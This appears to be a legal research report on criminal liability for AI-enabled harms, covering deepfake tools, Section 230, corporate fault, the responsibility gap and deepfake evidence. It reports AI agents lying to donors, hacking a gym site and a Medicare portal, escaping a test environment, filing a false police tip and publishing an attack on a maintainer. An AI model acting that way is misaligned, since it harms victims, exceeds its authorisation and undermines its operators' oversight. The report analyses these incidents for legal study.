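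In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought a civil case against the operators of 16 nudification websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He sued under California's unfair competition law, which allows civil claims based on breaches of other laws, including criminal ones. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The civil case had a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, and the city could seek an order against the business as a whole without tracing individual users.

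### The investigations of Grok

X's tool Grok has many ordinary uses, so X is not closely comparable to a developer who advertises "undress anyone". Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes* cites an analysis of Grok's images by the research group AI Forensics, which found that 53% contained people in minimal attire and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Many such images may fall outside laws that require nudity or sexual activity, even if they are humiliating.

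Most of the official responses have been regulatory. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into whether X had failed in its duties to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can impose large fines and, in extreme cases, seek to restrict access to X. According to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission and the British and Irish data protection authorities also opened formal investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, though people could get around the blocks with software that hides their location.

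In February 2026, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation into suspected offences including complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes. The complicity theory is stronger against X than against a company that only publishes a model, because Grok could post an edited photograph as a public reply on X's own platform. Prosecutors would also have better evidence of intent if X left the function unchanged after learning how people were using it.

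### *Twitter v. Taamneh* and Section 230

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is the main US authority on the liability of general-purpose services. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms but had done too little to remove it.

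The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The companies had treated the group like any other users, and their recommendation systems matched content to viewers regardless of what the content was. Failing to stop someone from misusing a service open to everyone was not enough for liability. The case concerned a civil statute, but the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, and a prosecutor would have to meet a test at least as strict.

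A provider of a general-purpose chatbot could rely on *Taamneh* if a fraudster used the chatbot to write emails. But Twitter carried messages that users had written, whereas a chatbot writes the message in response to a particular request, which weakens the comparison. The provider's position would also be weaker if it had noticed a particular offender and decided to keep serving him. *Taamneh* gives little help to the nudification developer, because he advertises the wrongful use.

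Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services a different defence by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It blocks state charges that are inconsistent with it but does not affect federal criminal law. Section 230 could be a serious obstacle to prosecuting the owners of the Manhattan sites under New York law if they only hosted videos that others had made and uploaded, but it would not protect them if they made the videos themselves.

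The protection probably does not extend to what a generative model produces. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information loses it. The customer of a nudification tool supplies only an innocent photograph, and the tool creates everything that makes the resulting picture unlawful. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, heard alongside *Taamneh*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the section does not protect AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the point.

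A Florida criminal investigation into OpenAI could test these limits. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, reportedly opened it in April 2026 over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Section 230 would be a weak defence, because ChatGPT generated the replies itself. The mental element is a greater obstacle to prosecution. A company is normally guilty through its employees, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the required intent. The chatbot's replies cannot substitute for that intent, and the same difficulty arises when an AI agent does harm unprompted.

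### Whether supplying a tool should be a crime

The case for a supply offence is strongest for tools built or advertised for abuse. One developer can enable thousands of offences by users whom the police will never identify, and prosecutors who rely on complicity have to start with those users. Banning such tools also does little harm, because few people have a lawful need for software that digitally undresses people in photographs. Legislatures accepted this reasoning for fraud and hacking tools before generative AI existed.

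One objection is that it is hard to separate abusive tools from ordinary ones. Suppose a researcher releases a general image model, a stranger adapts it to produce nudes, and someone else sells the result. The English offence plainly covers the stranger and the seller, but probably not the researcher, because a reasonable person would not think he had made the model for that use. If a jury disagreed, though, he would have to prove that he took "all reasonable steps", a vague standard for a defendant facing prison. Requiring the prosecution to prove that the supplier knew what the tool was for, as the Fraud Act does, would reduce that risk while still covering a developer who advertises "undress anyone".

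Critics can also say that a supply offence will rarely reach operators who hide their names or work abroad. This is a proof gap that new wording cannot close. But the English offence puts pressure on hosting companies that prosecutors can reach, because they lose their protection from liability if they learn what they are storing and leave it online. That could make the tools harder to find even if the police never arrest the developer.

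A supply offence is a poor way to control general-purpose models. The dispute is usually about whether the company's safeguards were good enough, and many employees may share responsibility for those safeguards without any of them wanting the model to be misused. A regulator can order better safeguards and fine the company without proving a crime. Criminal liability is easier to justify if managers knew that people were using the model for abuse on a large scale and chose to profit from it.

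## Harmful acts by AI agents that no person intended

A supplier can be an accomplice only to a crime that someone else commits. When an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no such crime. For example, when the charity's agent invented a grandson, the agent's owner knew nothing of the lie, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Intent is the hardest element to prove in such cases because the prosecution must show that a person had it. Server records can show what the agent did, and bank statements can show the loss. The agent's log may also contain a line such as "the site asks for a password, so I will look for another way in". That line would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written it, but because software generated it, it does little for the prosecution unless a person read it or had reason to.

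### What the owner knew or should have known

The liability of the agent's owner depends on how far he was involved in the lie.

| The owner's involvement | Example | Basis of liability |
|---|---|---|
| He directs the act | He tells the agent to pose as donors' grandchildren | Direct liability, as if he had made the calls himself |
| He foresees it | He has read logs in which the agent lied to donors, and leaves it running | Recklessness, or intent if he was virtually certain that it would lie again |
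| He should have foreseen it | The manual warns that the agent invents stories to meet targets, but he never reads it | Negligence |
| He could not have foreseen it | Nobody has known this agent or a similar one to lie | None |

An owner who foresaw a risk of harm may still escape conviction, because many offences require intent or knowledge rather than recklessness. England's Fraud Act, however, covers a defendant who knows that his statement might be untrue, so an owner who has read the logs could be guilty if the court treats the agent's messages as his own and finds him dishonest. Switching the logs off to avoid learning the truth may not protect him. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed from criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated deliberate avoidance of a highly probable fact as knowledge.

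Negligence requires no awareness of the risk, but it is rarely enough for the offences in this report. Fraud, forgery and federal stalking all require more than carelessness. Section 15 of the German criminal code makes negligence punishable only where the law expressly provides for it, mainly in cases of death, injury and certain dangers to the public. English harassment law is an exception because it covers defendants who ought to have known the effect of their conduct, even if they did not.

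The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes a case near the bottom of the table. A man asked his agent to book a gym class, and the agent used an interface the gym had left open to remove a stranger from the waiting list. An ordinary user has little reason to expect this from a booking request, so a court would probably treat it as an accident on his part, though he would have a weaker excuse if it happened again.

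An owner can also become liable after the agent has acted. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, even if by accident, and did nothing once he knew of it. An owner who discovers that his agent is sending false appeals and does not stop it is in a similar position.

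### Innocent agency

A person who commits a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible, such as a young child, is guilty as if he had done it himself. Lawyers call this innocent agency. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse poison and described it as medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder although the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned. By the same reasoning, a man who tells an AI agent to empty a pensioner's account has no defence if it uses a method he never thought of.

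Innocent agency strictly concerns human intermediaries, and courts hardly need it for software, which they can treat as a tool. In US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) reaches the same result by covering anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he or another person performed it directly. In each case, the prosecution must still prove the defendant's own mental element. Innocent agency can connect an AI agent's act to a person who intended it, but it does not supply the missing intent when the owner only wanted donations.

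### Companies that run agents

Companies run many AI agents, but a company, like an AI agent, has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the state of mind of certain people. English courts traditionally looked to those who direct the company, and since 2023 a company can also be liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits. US federal courts count any employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is neither a manager nor an employee in law, so prosecutors must still find a guilty person within the company.

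Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intent or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. For offences of negligence, they can rely on the company's conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent. These rules work for badly run organisations, but they were written for wrongdoing by people. The Code treats the acts of a company's employees, officers and agents as acts of the company, and a court would have to decide whether "agent" can include software, which has no legal personality. If it cannot, prosecutors would have to argue that the employees who ran the software caused the result.

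Civil law can deal with these acts more easily than criminal law, because a civil court can decide who should bear a loss without finding that anyone deserves punishment. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will often be liable under contract, negligence, privacy and consumer protection law for what their AI agents do.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest test so far came in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions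 without an account or password, had read parts of internal files, and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

The nearest offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally caused the access and knew it was unauthorised. An employee who had broken in personally would probably have been guilty. But OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and nothing public suggests that any employee knew of the break-in at the time. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents a poor fit for such offences, because the prosecutor must attribute intention and knowledge to whoever deployed them.

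Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, argued for prosecution, saying OpenAI could have prevented the breach simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Failing to do so is good evidence of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness if employees had recognised the danger, but neither is enough under section 478.1. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's culture tolerated unauthorised access, or that someone there was virtually certain it would happen.

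OpenAI could also say that it had no reason to expect a research task to end in a break-in. That claim will be harder to make in future. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed intrusions into three organisations during its own security tests. Above the Law, a legal news site, compared the Hugging Face test to a crash test. It argued that the test did not look criminally reckless, because removing a model's guardrails is the standard way to measure its hacking ability and OpenAI had tried to contain the model. The comparison is fair for a security test in a closed environment, but less persuasive for an agent with live internet access and an everyday task, particularly now that developers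 know what can happen.

Australian authorities set up a taskforce and ordered a review. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and said that more incidents were likely. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a new regulator. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

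Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says that no Australian offence covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. The gap is wider for unauthorised access, because even proven negligence would not be enough for a conviction.

### A false police tip and a hostile article

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In a July case reported by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Pennsylvania's offence of false reports covers someone who pretends to give the police information about a crime while knowing that he has none. Submitting the tip fits that description, but the knowledge requirement is not met unless an employee knew what the model was sending. A more serious version of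 the offence requires intent to implicate another person, which would be even harder to establish.

The tip ended up marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. No charges appear to have followed. If the tip had named an innocent man and led to his arrest, the harm would have been far greater, but the same element of the offence would have been missing.

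In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used open-source software project, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking his character and motives. Someone who said they ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the article.

The nearest offence is harassment, but it requires a course of conduct, and one article is a weak basis for that. Under the US federal stalking statute, the prosecution would also have to prove that the person who ran the agent (the operator) intended to harass or intimidate him. An English prosecutor would need to show only that the operator ought to have known the effect of the course of conduct. The agent's standing instructions would be important evidence of this. An operator who had told it to push back hard against anyone who rejected its work could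 foresee a personal attack more easily than one who had told it to fix bugs. Under the reasoning in *Miller*, leaving the article online after learning of it would also count against the operator. No prosecution appears to have followed. The operator's anonymity would also make a case harder to prove.

### The negligence dilemma

Lowering the required mental element to negligence would not settle these cases, because it is unclear what a careful person should foresee. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call this the "negligence dilemma". People who deploy an AI system know that it may cause harm, but they cannot predict how. They will nearly always escape liability if the law requires them to foresee the particular harm, but if a general awareness that something may go wrong is enough, they are in effect liable for any harm the system causes.

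They argue that people cannot escape liability just because an AI system is uncontrollable. A zoo director who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are uncontrollable, because that is why he had to keep it in. They also reject strict liability for everyone involved as disproportionate, since society benefits from AI. As a compromise, they suggest punishing only those who depart from state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures against the risk. A chatbot that gives a false and perhaps defamatory answer once in 10,000 uses might then count as a socially acceptable risk.

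The tiger comparison is strongest for someone who releases a powerful agent without safeguards. The man who wanted a gym class is more like the owner of a dog that has never bitten anyone. The compromise also depends on standards that the industry is still developing, so a court might have to judge a developer's care by the practices of a few competitors.

European governments disagree about how serious the problem is. In its reply to the Council of Europe, Belgium said that most intentional offences would probably go unpunished unless someone had used or programmed the system expressly to commit them. It also expected uncertainty about negligence, except where the user has total control over the system or none, because the effects of a system that keeps changing are harder to foresee. Even so, Belgium planned no specific measures. Georgia called the problem one of the most acute challenges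 AI poses for criminal law, but was wary of international rules while national law was undeveloped.

Germany replied that its case law leaves no such dilemma, because courts can treat AI systems as products and apply criminal product liability. It relied on the Federal Court of Justice's "leather spray" decision of 1990. People who used a company's spray had developed breathing problems, some of them life-threatening, and experts could not identify the ingredient responsible. The court held that the prosecution did not have to explain how the spray caused the harm if it could rule out other causes. A court therefore need not understand why an AI model produced a harmful output, provided that the model demonstrably caused the harm.

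This is a good answer to the problem of opaque software, but it establishes only causation, not what the developer should have foreseen. Germany adds that the EU AI Act's duties of care will help to define negligence. That is more relevant, though the duties will help less with private users of agents. A greater difficulty is that German law punishes negligent bodily injury, the harm in the leather spray case, but has no offence of negligent fraud, stalking or data spying. It may therefore cover a delivery robot that runs someone over but not the false grandson or the Medicare break-in.

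In the leather spray case, the company's managers met after the first reports of injuries and decided against a recall. The court treated injuries after that meeting as intentional harm, because the managers then knew of the danger. A court could reason similarly about an AI developer that learns of a harmful pattern in its agent's behavior and keeps the agent running, at least where people are hurt. Germany does not punish companies under criminal law, and it acknowledges that finding the responsible person in a large company is difficult, but its courts can hold the management jointly responsible.

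### Objective standards for AI

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge them and the people behind them by objective standards. The law could treat a system as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require the people who design and deploy it to reduce risk to a reasonable level. The paper also argues that replacing a human agent with software should not reduce the care a company owes the public.

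The last point is persuasive. If a charity's employee defrauded donors, the employee could be prosecuted, and it seems perverse that automation should leave nobody to prosecute. But Ayres and Balkin draw mainly on civil law, with examples such as defamation and copyright. Treating the charity's agent as if it intended to deceive would help the grandmother recover her money. If a criminal court did the same and then transferred that fictional intent to the owner, it would convict him of a lie he never knew about. The idea of reasonable risk reduction suits criminal law better, as the basis of a separate offence that describes what the owner actually did wrong.

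### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch treat convicting an AI system as a serious option, focusing on harm that would be criminal if a person caused it but that nobody can trace to a culpable individual. They argue that a conviction could publicly condemn the wrong, and that destroying or reprogramming a valuable system would give its owners a reason to be careful. They answer the objection that an AI has no mind by noting that the law already punishes companies, which have none either.

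Unlike AI systems, companies act through people, who can read the law, fear a fine and change the company's practices. A company's intent is also usually that of a real person. Punishing an AI would deter only the people who own or develop it, and the law can target them directly. It would also raise practical questions, such as whether a court that condemns one copy of a model must condemn every other copy. A conviction could help the developer by shifting blame to its product.

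Abbott and Sarch themselves conclude that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. They prefer smaller changes, including new negligence offences for people who develop or use AI carelessly, and a rule that each system must have a designated person who answers for it. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the question of legal personality for AI again in a 2025 discussion paper. It warned of harm for which no person would be liable, but proposed no reforms. Legal personality might allow an AI system to hold insurance or pay compensation, but these civil law benefits would not make punishment meaningful.

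### Offences for developers and operators

The law can also punish people for creating a risk. In England, under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence even if he neither intended nor foresaw this. In *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that some act or omission of the owner must have contributed to the situation. An endangerment offence for AI could similarly apply to anyone who gives an agent access to live systems without adequate monitoring, even if the agent does no damage.

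The advantage of such an offence is that the prosecution would not have to prove that anyone foresaw a particular harm. But it would also cover careless people whose agents caused no harm, and it is much harder to tell whether monitoring was "adequate" than whether a dog was running loose. The legality principle would require more precise duties, perhaps with a list of dangerous capabilities or systems. A private user could hardly be expected to meet the same duties as a laboratory.

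Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which makes a company liable for not stopping someone else's wrongdoing. The review after the Medicare breach suggested applying it to a developer whose model "engages in harmful conduct", if the developer did not take reasonable precautions. It also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These are options for the government to explore, and it has not published a draft offence.

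This legal approach comes from the UK's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The UK extended the approach to fraud in 2025. Neither offence covers an AI agent that acts unprompted, because each requires a person to have committed bribery or fraud. The Australian proposal drops that requirement and relies on the AI model's harmful conduct (葉, 2026, *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*).

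That change would close the responsibility gap, but its scope would depend mostly on how "harmful conduct" is defined. A broad reading could include the attack on Shambaugh, the false police tip or bad advice. A safer definition would cover only conduct that would be a serious offence if a person did it with the required intent. The legislature would also have to decide who must prove whether the company took reasonable steps. European human rights law, which does not bind Australia, allows a criminal statute to place some burdens on the defendant, but only within reasonable limits.

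On the known facts, the proposed offence would suit the Medicare case much better than unauthorised access does. The trial would be about whether OpenAI should have given internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards, and whether it monitored the agent properly. Michael Duffy of Monash University warns in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* that foreseeability and fault would still be hard to prove. The offence is also worded to cover the company that develops a model, so it would not apply to a private operator who carelessly sets up someone else's model.

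Britain has already decided who is responsible for one kind of autonomous system, the self-driving car. In 2022, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended that the person in the driving seat should not be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, responsibility passes to the company behind the vehicle, which faces mainly regulatory sanctions but can be criminally liable if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes a similar argument about AI in general. It says that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm.

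Self-driving cars always have a known company to hold responsible because they need official authorisation, which most AI agents do not. For those agents, Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be more useful than a new crime. He points to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Walsh objects that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. His objection supports personal liability for managers who knowingly ignore a serious danger, but not for those who make an honest misjudgement about a new system. Under Santow's division, the regulator would normally handle a first unexpected break-in, but a company that learned of it and changed nothing could be prosecuted for the next one.

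## Proving who made the material and that it is synthetic

Even where an offence covers the use of a deepfake, the prosecution may have to prove that the material is false, that AI produced it, and that the defendant is responsible for it. Investigators call the last of these attribution, and every prosecution requires it. But many offences do not require proof that the material is false, and very few require proof that AI was involved.

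| Offence | Must the material be false? | Does it matter how it was made? |
|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | The scheme must involve a material falsehood | No |
| Stalking (England and US) | No | No |
| Sharing an intimate image (England) | No, the offence covers real and fake images | No |
| Publishing a digital forgery (US) | Yes | Yes, but any technological means is enough |
| New Hampshire deepfake offence | Yes | Yes, someone must have digitally altered it, with or without AI |
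| US child pornography statutes | No, the image must usually show a real child | Yes, if the defendant says AI generated the child |

The Netherlands told the Council of Europe that its offences are technology-neutral, according to Peralta Gutiérrez. But an AI-specific offence can require prosecutors to prove that AI made the material. If a statute covered only AI-generated images, a defendant could say he made his by hand with ordinary editing software, and the jury would have to acquit if it thought that might be true. Legislatures have mostly avoided this problem by using broader wording, as in the New Hampshire offence that a jury acquitted Jaxen Cole of.

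US prosecutions over child abuse images raise the reverse problem, because a defendant may claim that AI generated the images and that they show no real child. Prosecutors can often answer this by matching the files to known images of identified victims, but that doesn't work for a new image of an unknown child. English prosecutors can avoid the question because the law there also covers pseudo-photographs.

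### Evidence from devices, accounts and platforms

Eric Eiswert, a Maryland school principal, denied making the remarks in a fake recording of him, and the police consulted two outside experts. One found traces of AI-generated content that someone had edited afterwards, and the other found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Neither finding identified a suspect. The police connected the recording to Dazhon Darien through an email account linked to his telephone number and through school network records showing that he had searched for AI tools.

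Most of the successful prosecutions in this report relied on similarly ordinary evidence, such as the IP address and the confession in the Amsterdam case. To prove that a video is false, investigators can compare it with the original footage, as the police could in Cole's case, or show that the person in it was somewhere else at the time.

The best evidence may be the AI company's records. If they show a user's uploaded photograph, his instruction and the resulting image, they can prove that the image is fake and AI-generated, and link it to an account. The prosecution must still prove that the defendant was using the account, for example with evidence from his phone. Software that runs on the offender's own computer, like the image generator in *Anderegg*, may leave no company records, so the police need to find the computer.

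### How reliable detection tools are

Detection software estimates whether a recording is synthetic from patterns in the file. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 study by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested such tools on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source tools' scores for separating fakes from genuine material fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier tests. Commercial tools did better. The best were right about 78% of the time on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, but did not match human forensic analysts. In 2025, the Australian research agency CSIRO reported that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

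Even a fairly accurate detection tool can mislead a court if fakes are rare. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time about both real and fake recordings, and the police use it on 1,000 recordings, of which 50 are fake. It will flag 45 of the fakes and 95 genuine recordings, so only about a third of the flagged recordings will be fake. A detector's result can justify further investigation, but on its own it is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

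Human listeners are not a reliable alternative. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the real one about 80% of the time and recognised AI-generated voices as synthetic only about 60% of the time. This weakens a traditional method of proof under US evidence rules, which allow a witness who knows a voice to identify it.

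Some AI tools mark their output by attaching signed data that records how a file was made, or by adding a watermark that software can detect. A valid mark is good evidence of AI origin, but its absence proves little. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate*, a 2026 article on deepfake fraud, reports that offenders frequently strip out such data, citing a company in the detection business.

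### Claims that genuine recordings are fake

The same uncertainty can help a guilty defendant. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* cites Erica Yew, of the American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley, who says people in court are dismissing genuine evidence as deepfakes and submitting AI-generated video as genuine. In a California housing dispute, for example, a judge concluded that a video offered as evidence had been made with generative AI.

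Defence lawyers have begun to suggest that evidence against their clients might be fake, an argument that CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* calls "the deepfake defense". In 2022, the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first person tried over the attack on the US Capitol, suggested that images of his client might be deepfakes. The jury convicted Reffitt after hearing other evidence, including testimony from his son. The argument is likely to be more effective where a single recording is the only evidence, because the defendant needs only to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt and does not have to prove that the recording is fake.

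Judges already have ways to limit unsupported claims of fakery. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a civil case, a federal judge set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

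### Proposed US evidence rules

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The committee responsible for those rules has drafted an addition for suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a procedure in two steps:

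1. The party challenging the recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. The party offering the recording must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The draft would have little effect on how prosecutors present the deepfake, since they would offer it as a fake. It would matter more for other evidence, such as a recorded confession that the defendant says is fabricated. Even if the judge admitted the recording, the jury could still decide not to believe it.

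One weakness of the draft is that its stricter test applies only to material made with AI. A party who could show that a recording was probably fake, but not that generative AI was used, would have to rely on the ordinary rule. In a survey reproduced in papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a judge mentioned an informant who gave US prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The informant later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The survey does not say whether AI produced the evidence, but the harm to the innocent person would have been the same either way.

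A separate draft, Rule 707, concerns AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. It could apply when a police officer runs a video through a detector and reports the score without knowing how the tool works. Under the latest version, the prosecution would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced a reliable result. The judge would also be expected to consider whether anyone had tested the tool in similar circumstances. This could exclude many of the detectors that performed badly on real-world fakes.

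Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided against an amendment on deepfakes for now because courts had rarely faced the problem, but it kept its draft in reserve. It had published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought a rule was already urgently needed, especially in criminal cases, while others preferred to wait. The committee also held back its draft of Rule 707, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that Rule 707 is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

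The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rules were needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* nevertheless describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking.

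The survey gives some support for waiting. Of the 931 federal judges who responded, 15 had dealt with a claim that audiovisual evidence was a deepfake, mostly in civil cases. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports a 45% response rate. Among judges who had not faced such a claim, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger, so most would already follow something like the first step of the draft. But the survey counts only challenges, so it cannot show how many false recordings nobody questioned. It also does not cover state courts, which handle most US prosecutions.

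### Offenders and evidence in other countries

A fraudster in one country may use an AI service in a second and a platform in a third to reach a victim in a fourth. The police usually have to ask foreign authorities for the companies' records, and the companies may delete them before the request succeeds. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that Slovakia has suggested that any Council of Europe instrument on deepfakes should set periods for keeping computer data. Seven of the 16 states that answered his questionnaire wanted such an instrument to cover jurisdiction, and seven wanted it to cover cooperation between countries.

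Some agreements let investigators approach foreign companies directly, but whether an agreement applies can depend on the penalty for the offence. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British authorities can order US companies to hand over data about serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud and the more serious stalking offences qualify, but making a sexual deepfake of an adult (maximum six months) and sharing one (maximum two years) do not. For those two offences, the police must rely on slower requests between governments or on what the company discloses voluntarily.

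A gap in one country's criminal law can also make it harder to prove a case in another, because a state may refuse to help with an investigation if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. This is one way a lack of national legislation can hamper an operation like Europol's against AI-generated child abuse material. Cooperation can work where both countries treat the conduct as criminal, as when American investigators shared evidence that led to an arrest in Nice.

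### What charge rates show

Online offences rarely lead to charges in England and Wales. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported that 4,816 fraud offences resulted in a charge or summons in the year to March 2022, down from 6,402 five years earlier. That was well under 1% of the frauds recorded, and victims report only a minority of frauds. Police figures obtained by the domestic abuse charity Refuge show that only about 4% of intimate image offences recorded between January 2019 and July 2022 had led to a charge or summons.

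Police capacity is part of the explanation. The government acknowledged in its 2023 fraud strategy that fraud accounted for more than 40% of crime but received less than 1% of police resources. Fraud has also kept growing. Cases of criminals using stolen card details for remote purchases rose from 1.36 million in the first half of 2024 to 1.66 million in the first half of 2025, according to the National Crime Agency (2026). Criminals do not need AI for most such fraud, but the police must investigate AI-enabled cases with the same limited resources.

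CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a study by a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* lists the study's main recommendations, including an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency and a Europol working group. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* adds that the researchers wanted a central database of AI tools that criminals misuse, and found skills shortages in law enforcement and gaps in regulation. These recommendations concern the capacity to investigate, not new offences. They indicate where practitioners see the problem, though the study was about policing, not how crimes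 are defined.

Charge rates for fraud support the same conclusion. The police record a fraud only if they think the conduct fits an existing offence, so when a recorded fraud does not result in a charge, the cause is usually a lack of evidence, an unidentified offender or a decision not to investigate.

The 4% figure for intimate images is harder to interpret. The offence then in force required intent to cause distress, so some cases may have failed because the offender had another motive. It also excluded deepfakes, so complaints about them may never have entered the figures. Recorded crime statistics omit conduct that is not a crime, so they cannot measure how much an offence's definition leaves out.

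These figures also do not identify AI-enabled cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

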